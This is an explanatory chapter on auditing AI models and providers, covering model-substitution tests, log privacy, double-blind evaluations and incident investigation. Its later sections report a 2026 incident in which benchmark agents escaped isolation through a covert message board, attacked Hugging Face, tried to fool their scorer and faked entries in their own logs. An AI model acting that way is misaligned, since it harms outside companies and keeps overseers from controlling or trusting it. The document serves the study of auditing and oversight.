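The audit requires little computation or data transfer. A 128-kilobyte table can hold about a million yes-or-no answers. Apart from some initial preparation, one lookup in such a table takes about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of traffic, so five hundred lookups would take about half a second and 4 megabytes. The bank also has to score 5,000 applications instead of 500, which is little extra work for a small network.

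But the auditor needs the bank's cooperation, or a regulator that can compel it. The bank must help to choose the candidates, label them and run the retrieval software. Because it knows all 5,000 candidates, it could also give them fairer answers than it gives its customers. The auditor could detect this only through the known cases. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues suggest running the committed model on encrypted applications, so that the bank never sees the candidates, but this takes far more computation.

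### Which language model is answering

Customers of language models often want to know whether they are getting the model they pay for. If they receive only text, they can compare it with text from a copy of the model that they trust.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether a service runs the model it claims to offer. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to her trusted copy of the model, and counts the positions at which pairs of answers differ. If answers from different sources differ significantly more than answers from the same source, she concludes that the models differ. By this test, 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models deviated from the published weights.

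*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that copies of the same model can differ a lot even at a reputable provider, because providers use different software, so the 11 providers were not necessarily cheating. The test also misses some real changes. When Cai and colleagues served smaller models at lower precision, the test detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest service.

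Karvonen and colleagues point out that such tests check only whether the outputs fit the reference model's distribution, whereas Token-DiFR checks each token against a shared seed.

#### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. When Bruckner asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. He put ten such questions, on topics such as numbers, colours and animals, to 165 models in four languages, using 326,000 requests that cost $34.44 in total.

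To compare two models, he measures how much their answers to each question differ, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no answers in common), and averages the results. Two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, and answers from different models were typically 0.46 apart. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test can wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models while wrongly accepting 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, both error rates are 10.6%.

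A customer should expect more errors than this. The genuine comparisons used two halves of the same collection of answers, but a customer would compare her provider's answers with those from a different provider. When Bruckner made that comparison for models that several providers offered, the test's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.88. His impostors were the other models in the study, while a cheating provider would probably choose a model closely related to the advertised one. The study left out models that always reason before answering, since their first visible word comes from a different process.

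Bruckner found several anomalies in commercial services. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen3 model, about the distance between two halves of the same model's answers. In 10 of 34 comparisons between two providers of the same model, the providers' answers were further apart than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Llama-3.2-3B differed by 0.716 between Cloudflare and Parasail, and GPT-4 differed by 0.392 between Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI's own service.

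Bruckner stresses that he is reporting statistical deviations and not accusing anyone of fraud, because updated weights or precision that was openly reduced could also explain them. The GPT-4 result supports his caution, since the same distance would look suspicious if it came from a less well-known provider.

#### Surprising answers

A provider may also send only some of its requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs her own copy of the model over each answer. For each token $t$, she calculates its surprisal $s_t$, which is higher the less likely the model was to choose that token. She also calculates the average surprisal $H_t$ and the variance $\sigma_t^2$ that she would expect if the model had chosen the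 token itself. The score for the whole answer is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

An ordinary answer from the right model scores around 0. An honest provider may use an unusual temperature or add its own instructions, but this tends to shift all the scores together. The auditor adjusts the temperature in her calculation until the scores add up to roughly zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. She flags the provider if the count exceeds what she would expect under any of 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running the model. In the experiments, this limit was 5 to 8 answers out of 200.

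Mei and colleagues tested this method on 26 services they considered honest, and it falsely flagged each one in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The next table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a provider that used another model for 10% of its answers. Short answers were at most 30 tokens long and generated with fixed settings, while long answers were up to 400 tokens long and generated with the provider's default settings.

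| Advertised model | Model used for 10% of answers | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The test easily detects a model from another company but can completely miss the previous version of the same model. Even with 400 long answers, it didn't detect the older Qwen model from the developer's platform. An audit of 200 requests cost at most 16 cents in fees and took 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor. Mei and colleagues also set the limits for a two-sample test and a rank-based test to allow for the same legitimate differences, and neither detected any of the 10% substitutions they tried.

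The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, so customers can't use this test on models whose weights are secret. She also has to anticipate how honest providers run the model. When Mei and colleagues left penalties for repeated words out of their list of legitimate settings, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers. Even with the full list, the test flagged one provider that openly added its own instructions to every request in 79% to 99% of audits.

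### A weaker model that passes

All these tests depend on the provider not having adapted its model to them. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) studied a provider that trains a weaker model to pass as the stronger one it advertises. The provider knows how the test works and what type of questions it uses, but not the exact questions. They report that, after inexpensive training, weaker models consistently passed representative identity tests, kept passing as the tests changed over time, and remained useful for ordinary work.

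An auditor with a limited budget asks a limited range of questions, and a provider that can predict this range only has to imitate the stronger model within it. Bruckner argues that a provider able to imitate a model's answers to arbitrary everyday questions might as well run the real one, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a small model can't imitate a large one in everything, but a provider can pass the audit without imitating that much. Passing is therefore good evidence against careless substitution but much weaker evidence against deliberate substitution.

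### When queries are enough

The bank's auditor can catch false answers to her queries if she has answers the bank gave before it knew about the audit, such as those on applicants' receipts. In the earlier example, the bank changed 40 of 2,000 answers, or 2%. She would need 149 known cases, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of catching at least one change, provided the bank can't recognise them. All 40 changes were among the 460 women its network had refused, so 33 known cases would be enough if she used only refused women. She should include some approved men as well, because the bank could also shrink the gap by changing their answers to refusals.

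If the bank might change its model after the audit, more queries help only if the model is of a simple type. Otherwise the bank has to commit to the weights, and the auditor has to check later decisions against that commitment. Checking the bank's refusal of the woman's application in March also requires such a commitment, because a statistical test of thousands of answers can't show which model produced hers.

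A customer who suspects that a provider is serving a weaker model trained to imitate the promised one could ask for checks on the model's activations. These checks should be harder to pass with a weaker model, but they require the provider's cooperation.

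## What audit evidence reveals about people and models

A provider that won't give an auditor its model's activations may be hiding something, but it may also be protecting secrets. Audit evidence can expose several parties:

- **The person the decision is about.** The record of a refused loan contains her income and debts.
- **Bystanders.** Images from a crash show everyone who happened to be in the street, and a robot's microphone picks up visitors as well as its owner.
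- **The provider.** *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, so their owners guard the weights closely. Secrecy can also keep a decision fair. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) wants to hide the weights and scoring criteria from applicants for grants, who could otherwise tailor their proposals to the model.
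- **The auditor.** Her questions reveal the test, and a provider that knows the test can train its model to pass.

### Guessing and linking hashes

Providers often try to protect people by replacing the identifiers in a log with hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards, but anyone can run it forwards on every possible input. A nine-digit identifier, such as a US Social Security number, has a billion possible values. At ten million hashes a second, a computer can try them all in

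$$\frac{10^9}{10^7} = 100 \text{ seconds.}$$

Whoever runs it can then match every hash in the log to its identifier.

The bank can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each identifier before hashing it, as it does with the data on its receipts. If the random value has 128 bits, an attacker has to try up to $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ values to test a single guess at the identifier, which would take about $10^{24}$ years at the same speed.

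The random value has to stay secret. If the log lists it next to the hash, the attacker can include it in every guess and again needs at most 100 seconds per record. Using a different public value for each record slows an attack on the whole log, because the attacker has to repeat the guesses for each record. A million records would then take up to three years instead of 100 seconds, but an attacker who wants only one person's record would still need at most 100 seconds.

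Hashes can also expose people even when nobody can guess the input. Suppose the bank adds the same secret value to every identifier before hashing it. An applicant then gets the same hash each time she applies, so anyone with the log can see that one person applied in January, March and June. A neighbour who knows when she visited the bank in March can find that entry by its time and learn about the other two applications.

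A new random value for each record breaks these links, but then the auditor can't count how many people the bank refused twice. If she needs these counts, the bank could use one secret value per audit, which links records within the audit but not across audits.

### Deleting from a permanent log

A woman whose loan application a bank refused may later want the bank to delete her data. European data protection law gives her this right in some circumstances, with exceptions such as data needed for a legal claim. But engineers build tamper-evident logs so that nobody can quietly remove an entry. Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, points out that a system for governing AI agents can end up storing its customers' most sensitive data in its most permanent component.

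Oswal finds fault with three common remedies:

- If the provider blacks out data before writing the entry, the log commits to something other than what happened, and an auditor can't tell what is missing.
- If it hashes every field, a program can't apply rules to the fields, such as a rule against emailing outsiders.
- If it encrypts the entry, whoever holds the key can still read it, and that is usually the party under audit.

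The bank can avoid most of the conflict by putting only commitments in the permanent log, each a hash of an applicant's record combined with a random number. It keeps the record and the random number in an ordinary database and deletes both when the law requires it. The hash stays in the log, so every link in the chain still matches, and nobody can test guesses against it without the random number. Lawyers may still disagree about whether the hash counts as personal data.

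After a deletion, the auditor can no longer check the decision. A dishonest bank could also delete awkward refusals and claim that the applicants had asked it to. The log should therefore have an entry for each deletion, with a commitment to the applicant's signed request. An applicant who kept her receipt, her data and the random numbers can still prove what the bank decided.

### Testing a field without storing it

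Oswal's own design, field-tier minimisation, is for AI agents that need permission before they act, and it keeps most identifying data out of the log from the start. A policy engine, a program that applies a company's rules, needs some information about an email to decide whether the agent may send it. To apply a rule against emailing outsiders, for example, it needs only the part of the recipient's address after the @ sign.

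The design therefore sorts the fields of each type of action into three tiers. The engine receives "policy" fields unchanged, gets only a less revealing version of "derived" fields, and never receives "payload" fields. For one email in Oswal's tests, this gives:

| Field | Original value | What the policy engine receives |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient (derived) | Jane.Doe@Customer.COM | customer.com |
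| Attachments (derived) | Hashes of two files | The number 2 |
| Size of the text (policy) | 2,048 bytes | 2,048 bytes |
| Subject line (payload) | "patient 778812 discharge summary" | Nothing |

The process has four steps:

1. Software on the agent's side hashes all the original values together.
2. It reduces or removes fields according to their tiers. It also removes any field that nobody has classified.
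3. The policy engine applies its rules to what remains and allows or refuses the action.
4. The log stores the type of action, the decision, the rule that applied, the hash from step 1 and a hash of the table of tiers.

The software calculates the hash before it removes anything, so the company can later move a field to another tier without invalidating old entries. An auditor who obtains the original values can still check them against the log.

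Oswal's reference set of rules covers 19 fields across five types of action. The agent's side sends the engine 11 of these fields unchanged and six in reduced form, and withholds the other two. These counts reflect one company's classification, and Oswal didn't measure how many people an outsider could still identify.

Reducing a field safely is harder than it looks. An early version replaced parts of a file path only if they were entirely numbers or had a standard identifier format. It missed "patient-record-778812" because the number was inside a longer name. An automated test caught the error by searching the whole output for the patient's number. The current version always drops the last part of the path, so a company can no longer write a rule that allows only certain file types.

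The reduced fields still reveal a lot. The address of a specialist medical service suggests what is wrong with a patient even if her name is missing, and Oswal offers no remedy for this. An administrator can also move the subject line into the first tier with a single change. The engine would then receive every subject line in full without triggering an alarm, because no rule would have refused anything. Customers can set a limit that prevents this, but it is off by default.

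Oswal acknowledges other limits. The system runs only in a few private pilots, and nobody has shown that three tiers are enough for other companies' rules. The software on the agent's side could also hash false values, and the policy engine could not detect this. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the reduced fields came from the hashed values, but Oswal hasn't built one.

The hash contains no secret random value, a weakness that Oswal's analysis of leaks doesn't cover. Suppose an auditor knows the recipient and size of an email without attachments, expects a subject line like the one in the table, and is missing only the six-digit patient number. She needs at most a million guesses, which take a tenth of a second at ten million hashes a second. Adding a random value and keeping it on the agent's side would prevent this, and deleting the value later would make the hash useless for guessing.

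### Logging decisions about a screen

An assistant that watches a user's screen receives even more data that it doesn't need, such as passwords and messages from other people. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) proposes a layer of software between the screen and the assistant. This layer removes sensitive text before the assistant sees it, limits what the assistant may remember, and checks the assistant's replies. The layer logs these decisions but not the text on the screen.

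The released software doesn't capture live screens, so Negi and Beshane tested the removal step on 480 artificial screens showing content such as error logs and customer records. After ordinary text-recognition software had read the screens, 968 passwords, keys and personal details were still legible. PerceptFence removed 889 of them (92%), compared with 58% for Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data.

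On three types of screen not used in its development, PerceptFence removed 97% of the sensitive values but kept only 76% of the words needed for the user's task. It deleted one server's address all 45 times it appeared, although an engineer would need that address to fix the fault. An earlier version did much worse against deliberate disguises, such as digits separated by spaces or text in another encoding. It neutralised 40% of them, compared with 26% for Presidio.

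Suppose an auditor reads a log entry recording that PerceptFence removed one item at 10:14. She can't check whether the item was sensitive, or whether the software missed a second password on the screen. In the test, 79 sensitive values got through, and Negi and Beshane could count them only because they had planted them. The auditor could run the same test with passwords of her own, but she would learn how well the software works on average, not what happened at 10:14.

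Like other hash chains, the log also can't show whether someone has deleted its latest entries. In one of Negi and Beshane's examples, the log keeps hashes of the removed text. If a hash included no secret random value, anyone with the log could guess a Social Security number from it in 100 seconds, though a long random password would be safe.

If a car logged only its decisions and kept no camera images, bystanders' privacy would be protected, but investigators could never find out from an entry such as "no obstacle detected" whether a cyclist had been visible. Investigators need the images, so bystanders' privacy has to depend on limits on who may see the images and for how long.

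### Receipts that others can demand

An applicant's receipt helps her prove what the bank decided, but someone else may force her to show it. Voting researchers have studied this problem since Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra introduced the idea of receipt-freeness in 1994. A voting system is receipt-free if a voter can't prove to anyone how she voted, even if she wants to. If she could, a vote buyer could pay her once she proved she had voted as agreed, and a violent husband could demand proof of her vote.

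The voting machines described earlier let voters check them without creating such a proof, because they reveal the random number behind an encrypted ballot only if the ballot won't count. If they revealed it for ballots that do count, the voter could give it to a buyer, who could repeat the encryption and confirm how she voted.

A loan receipt lets the applicant prove the decision, so it can't be receipt-free. Encrypting receipts, as Sello does for AI agents, stops anyone but the owner from reading them, but it doesn't protect an owner who is pressured to decrypt them. Hu and colleagues, who designed receipts for agents' claims, warn that logs of receipts can retain sensitive content and identifiers that link records. They recommend collecting less data, restricting access and limiting how long anyone keeps the logs.

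### Who has read the file

Organisations often log who reads their records in order to restrict access, but the log is sensitive too. If bank staff can see that a fraud investigator has opened the file on one of their colleagues, they can warn that colleague.

*Auditing without Leaks Despite Curiosity* (Attiya, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to store data that hides the list of readers from other readers. Suppose three employees can read a file. The system records who has read the file in three bits, one per employee. The bits start in a random pattern, such as 101, that only auditors and the people who write to the file know. When the second employee reads the file, the system flips the second bit and gets 111. Another employee who sees 111 can't tell who has read the file, because she doesn't know the starting pattern. An auditor compares 111 with 101 and sees that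 the second employee read it. Whenever the contents of the file change, the system uses a new random pattern.

The system also returns the contents and flips the bit in a single operation. In a simpler design, an employee could read the file and then pretend his program had crashed before it updated the log. Attiya and colleagues prove that their design prevents this if employees use the software as intended and are merely curious. The design does not protect against a curious auditor, who can see the whole list of readers.

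### What repeated questions reveal

An auditor who sees only a model's answers can still learn more than the provider intended. The scorecard described earlier has a starting score and fixed points for each job year and each missed payment. She can recover all of these numbers with three made-up applications: one with no job years or missed payments, one with only a single job year, and one with only a single missed payment. A scorecard of this type with 200 inputs would take 201 applications. A neural network takes many more, and she would usually end up with an imitation rather than an exact copy.

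Some fairness audits deliberately rebuild the model and then use the copy to calculate the gap between groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* tested such an audit on a simple model trained on data about reoffending. The audit identified the provider's secret model exactly from a finite list of candidates.

The alternative in the paper is to ask only for comparisons. The auditor submits a man's application and a woman's, and learns only whether the model favours one of them. Suppose the bank approves 60% of men and 54% of women. In a random pair, it approves only the man with probability $0.60 \times 0.46 = 0.276$ and only the woman with probability $0.40 \times 0.54 = 0.216$. The difference is

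$$0.276 - 0.216 = 0.06,$$

which is exactly the gap between the approval rates. In the other 51% of pairs, the bank treats both applicants alike, and the auditor doesn't learn whether it approved or refused them.

On the reoffending data, a version of this method estimated the gap with an error of 0.019, or about two percentage points. When a simulated provider falsified some of its answers, the error rose to 0.021, while the error of the audit that rebuilds the model rose from 0 to 0.074. The comparisons also revealed far fewer individual decisions, but someone could still use them to copy the model. The paper proves that choosing a limited set of comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case, though it could be easy for a particular model.

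Repeated questions can also expose people. Suppose the bank tells an auditor that it refused 212 of 500 applicants, and later that it refused 211 of the 499 left when one woman is excluded. The auditor can then work out that the bank refused that woman. Neither answer reveals this on its own, so the bank has to check each new question against the ones it has already answered. This is harder when the audit hides the auditor's queries from the bank.

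An auditor may also be able to find out whether a person's data were used in training, which researchers call membership inference. Models often fit their training records more closely than new ones, so an unusually confident prediction suggests that the record was in the training data. If the bank trained a network only on customers who had defaulted, for example to predict how much they would repay, finding that a customer's record was used in training would reveal that she had defaulted.

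Auditors use the same technique to measure how much a model leaks, but *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) shows that a naive test can greatly overestimate the leak. Suppose the training records come from 2020 and the comparison records from 2026. An attacker could pick out the training records by their lower incomes, without using the model, and the test would wrongly count this as leakage. Many audits avoid this problem by choosing at random which records go into training, as in a medical trial. An auditor who examines a finished model can't do that, so she has to correct for such differences.

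### Answering a question without handing over the data

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, takes a different approach, in which the auditor and the provider agree on each question in advance. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes how its software, PySyft, does this:

1. The provider puts the real data on a server, along with a mock version that has the same columns but invented values.
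2. The auditor downloads the mock version and uses it to write and test her program.
3. She submits the program, and the provider reads it and decides whether to allow it.
4. If the provider agrees, the program runs on the real data and the auditor receives only the result.

At the bank, the auditor might submit a program that calculates the March refusal rates for men and women. She would receive two percentages without seeing any applicant's record. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), researchers used OpenMined's software in 2023 to study which videos Dailymotion had shown its users, but did not see the data themselves.

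This arrangement protects the provider better than the auditor. The provider can reject questions it doesn't like, and in OpenMined's simplest set-up the auditor has to trust that the data on the server are genuine. In the accompanying tutorial, the provider runs the program itself and uploads the result, so it could upload a false one. The auditor would be safer if the program also checked the data against a commitment made before the audit, and if the provider couldn't alter the result.

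The provider also sees the auditor's program, which is a problem if the program contains a secret test. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that usually either the evaluators hand over their test questions or the provider hands over its weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 language models.

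One solution puts the auditor's questions and the model's weights together inside trusted hardware. Both sides check the signed hash of the software before they upload anything, and the software runs only programs that both have approved. Either side can hide parts of its own program, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

OpenMined had tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but only on public material, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains. In 2026 two outside evaluators, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used the same approach to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret. AVERI used questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons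 and self-harm.

Trask and colleagues don't report how the model scored. Their figure of less than 5% for the extra computation comes from an earlier Nvidia article, not the pilot. They also list several gaps in the protection. Part of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite with functions from the agreed list, so AVERI had to accept code that it couldn't fully inspect. Outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy of the operating system, and Google's own service signs and verifies the attestation.

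The main weakness is that the design assumes the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer won't work together against the users. In this pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model under test. The pilot protected the main processor with Intel's technology, which TEE.fail had broken using physical access to a server. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google not to attack its own machines, though this is much better than sending Google their questions in plain text.

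## Investigating an incident from partial records

After a crash or a break-in, an investigator has to work with whatever records survive. She can still reach sound conclusions if she works in roughly this order:

1. Preserve what exists. After the crash with the cyclist, she secures the car's computers before anyone drives it again, and asks the manufacturer and nearby shops to keep their data and camera footage.
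2. Align the sources in time. A shop's camera clock may run 40 seconds fast, so she finds an event that appears in several records, such as the impact, and shifts the clocks to match.
3. List the gaps. She notes which seconds and which sensors no record covers, and why.
4. Test rival accounts. If the software never detected the cyclist, he should be missing from its list of objects. If it detected him and chose to drive on, he should be in the list.
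5. State her confidence in each finding separately. She may be almost certain of the car's speed and have only a guess about why it braked late.

The records an investigator needs depend on the suspected cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as dangerous training data), contextual factors (such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page) and cognitive factors (such as misunderstanding a request). It recommends collecting logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Logs can reveal a malicious web page or a misread request, but an investigator who suspects a problem in training needs the system documentation and access.

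### Three investigations of one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server, and they reached the internet through it. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

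Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began its own investigation after an alert on 19 July, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. By comparing records, the two companies could tell they were probably investigating the same incident.

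On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agreed period for the investigation to cover was 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all their material dates from 7 July or later. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

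| Investigator | Main evidence | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Activity on its own servers | The agents' instructions and reasoning, and OpenAI's internal systems |
| OpenAI | Its own logs, transcripts and training runs | Hugging Face's servers, except through its agents' activity and what Hugging Face shared |
| METR and Redwood Research | Message board, transcripts, talks with nine OpenAI researchers | Almost everything outside 7 to 13 July, the training runs, and the main model in action |

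### What OpenAI preserved

OpenAI discovered on 5 July that somebody had taken over the shared server. It took the server offline, kept its storage and started an empty replacement the next day. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the replacement. For the rest of that period, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

OpenAI copied the new message board on 20 July. By then agents had regained administrator access to the server, so they could have changed old messages before the copy. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletion in the transcripts and think a material change unlikely, but they had no transcripts from the break-in on 19 July. An outside witness with hourly hashes of the board could have checked whether old messages had changed.

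The investigators also couldn't use the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented them from testing, for instance, whether it would have behaved the same way if all its tasks had been solvable.

### Putting events in order

The transcripts had approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw time $t_0$ at step $a$ and time $t_1$ at step $b$, the estimate for step $k$ is

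$$t_k = t_0 + \frac{k - a}{b - a}\,(t_1 - t_0)$$

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100. If we assume every step took the same time, we estimate that step 60 happened at 10:10. This can be badly wrong if one step took 20 minutes and the others took seconds.

To measure the error in their estimated times, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. These tests somewhat understate the error, because known times tend to cluster and the tests rarely cover long stretches without any. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

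The two reports put most of the main events at nearly the same time:

| Event (UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Message board begins | About 23:00, 8 July | 16:01, 8 July |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | About 09:40, 10 July | 09:41, 10 July |
| A Hugging Face server first gives away internal data | About 04:40, 11 July | 04:38, 11 July |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | About 16:00, 11 July | 16:07, 11 July |

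This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines. The seven-hour difference in the first row may be because OpenAI counted the first test entry as the start of the board. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent that started the board made test entries for about seven hours before it wrote a message for others to read. The reports also differ on how many working credentials the agent found on 10 July, with two in one and 14 in the other.

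### Measuring what was missing

For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, most of them selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like that can miss agents who did things the searcher didn't already know about. To estimate how much it had missed, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them.

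OpenAI then used a much simpler selection rule and supplied transcripts of every ExploitGym run from that week that mentioned the board's location on the server, 1,196 in all. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93, identified an author or likely author for another six, and could not explain one.

The investigators conclude that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because if 4.7% of messages had come from agents outside the collection, a sample of 100 would still include at most one such message about 5% of the time. They estimate that they could read only a little over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts had pieces missing.

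The test also can't detect messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board contained at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the server. The investigators found this estimate plausible but didn't examine it closely. They also saw some agents share files through outside services.

### Where the accounts differ

The two reports explain the attack differently. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

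The transcripts provide a test of this explanation. An AI model classified the reasons given by 100 agents who joined the attack in the hour with the most new recruits. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89, so at least 86 agents had both. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they often found the two motives hard to tell apart. I have moderate confidence in their explanation and high confidence only that both motives were common.

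The evidence on impossible tasks is firmer because it rests on counts. OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, which made up 22% of the benchmark's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board, so difficulty was probably not the only cause.

Some agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. Neither group found large-scale falsification, though skilful forgeries would be the hardest to find.

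Only OpenAI's report covers the weeks before the attack in any detail. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The outsiders' agreement excluded this question, so readers have only the findings of OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

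### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of just that length would take more than 30 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk described the analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's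 bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt wrote that its results were often wrong or overconfident.

The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them on purpose, though they noticed no case of it. Future investigators could reduce this risk by using another company's model as well. They could also plant known events in some transcripts, count how many the model finds, and publish the resulting error rate with each finding.

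### How independent was the investigation?

Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI as forthcoming. It gave them unredacted transcripts, invited them back twice and let them question its researchers. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. They think the exercise set an excellent precedent.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It also limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. In return, they could state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important without disclosure in the text, and they stated that it had not. Readers can't check this statement, but it makes the report more informative than one with undisclosed cuts. The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies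 from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the text.

The Indian Express objects that OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the investigation to one week and gave the researchers access for only a few days. The formal period was 18 days, but the description fits the material they received. The limits on scope seem more serious than the redactions because they kept whole questions out of the report, including whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

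METR wants future investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it asks AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The investigators should find out:

- which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards
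- how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded
- whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training and deployment produced the behaviour

For the last two, METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The July investigators could do neither. In October, METR added that outsiders should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee.

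OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside groups meet some of these requests. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo Research, whose team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months with access to selected training data and unreleased models. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers can at least learn that information is missing.

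### A model's written reasoning as evidence

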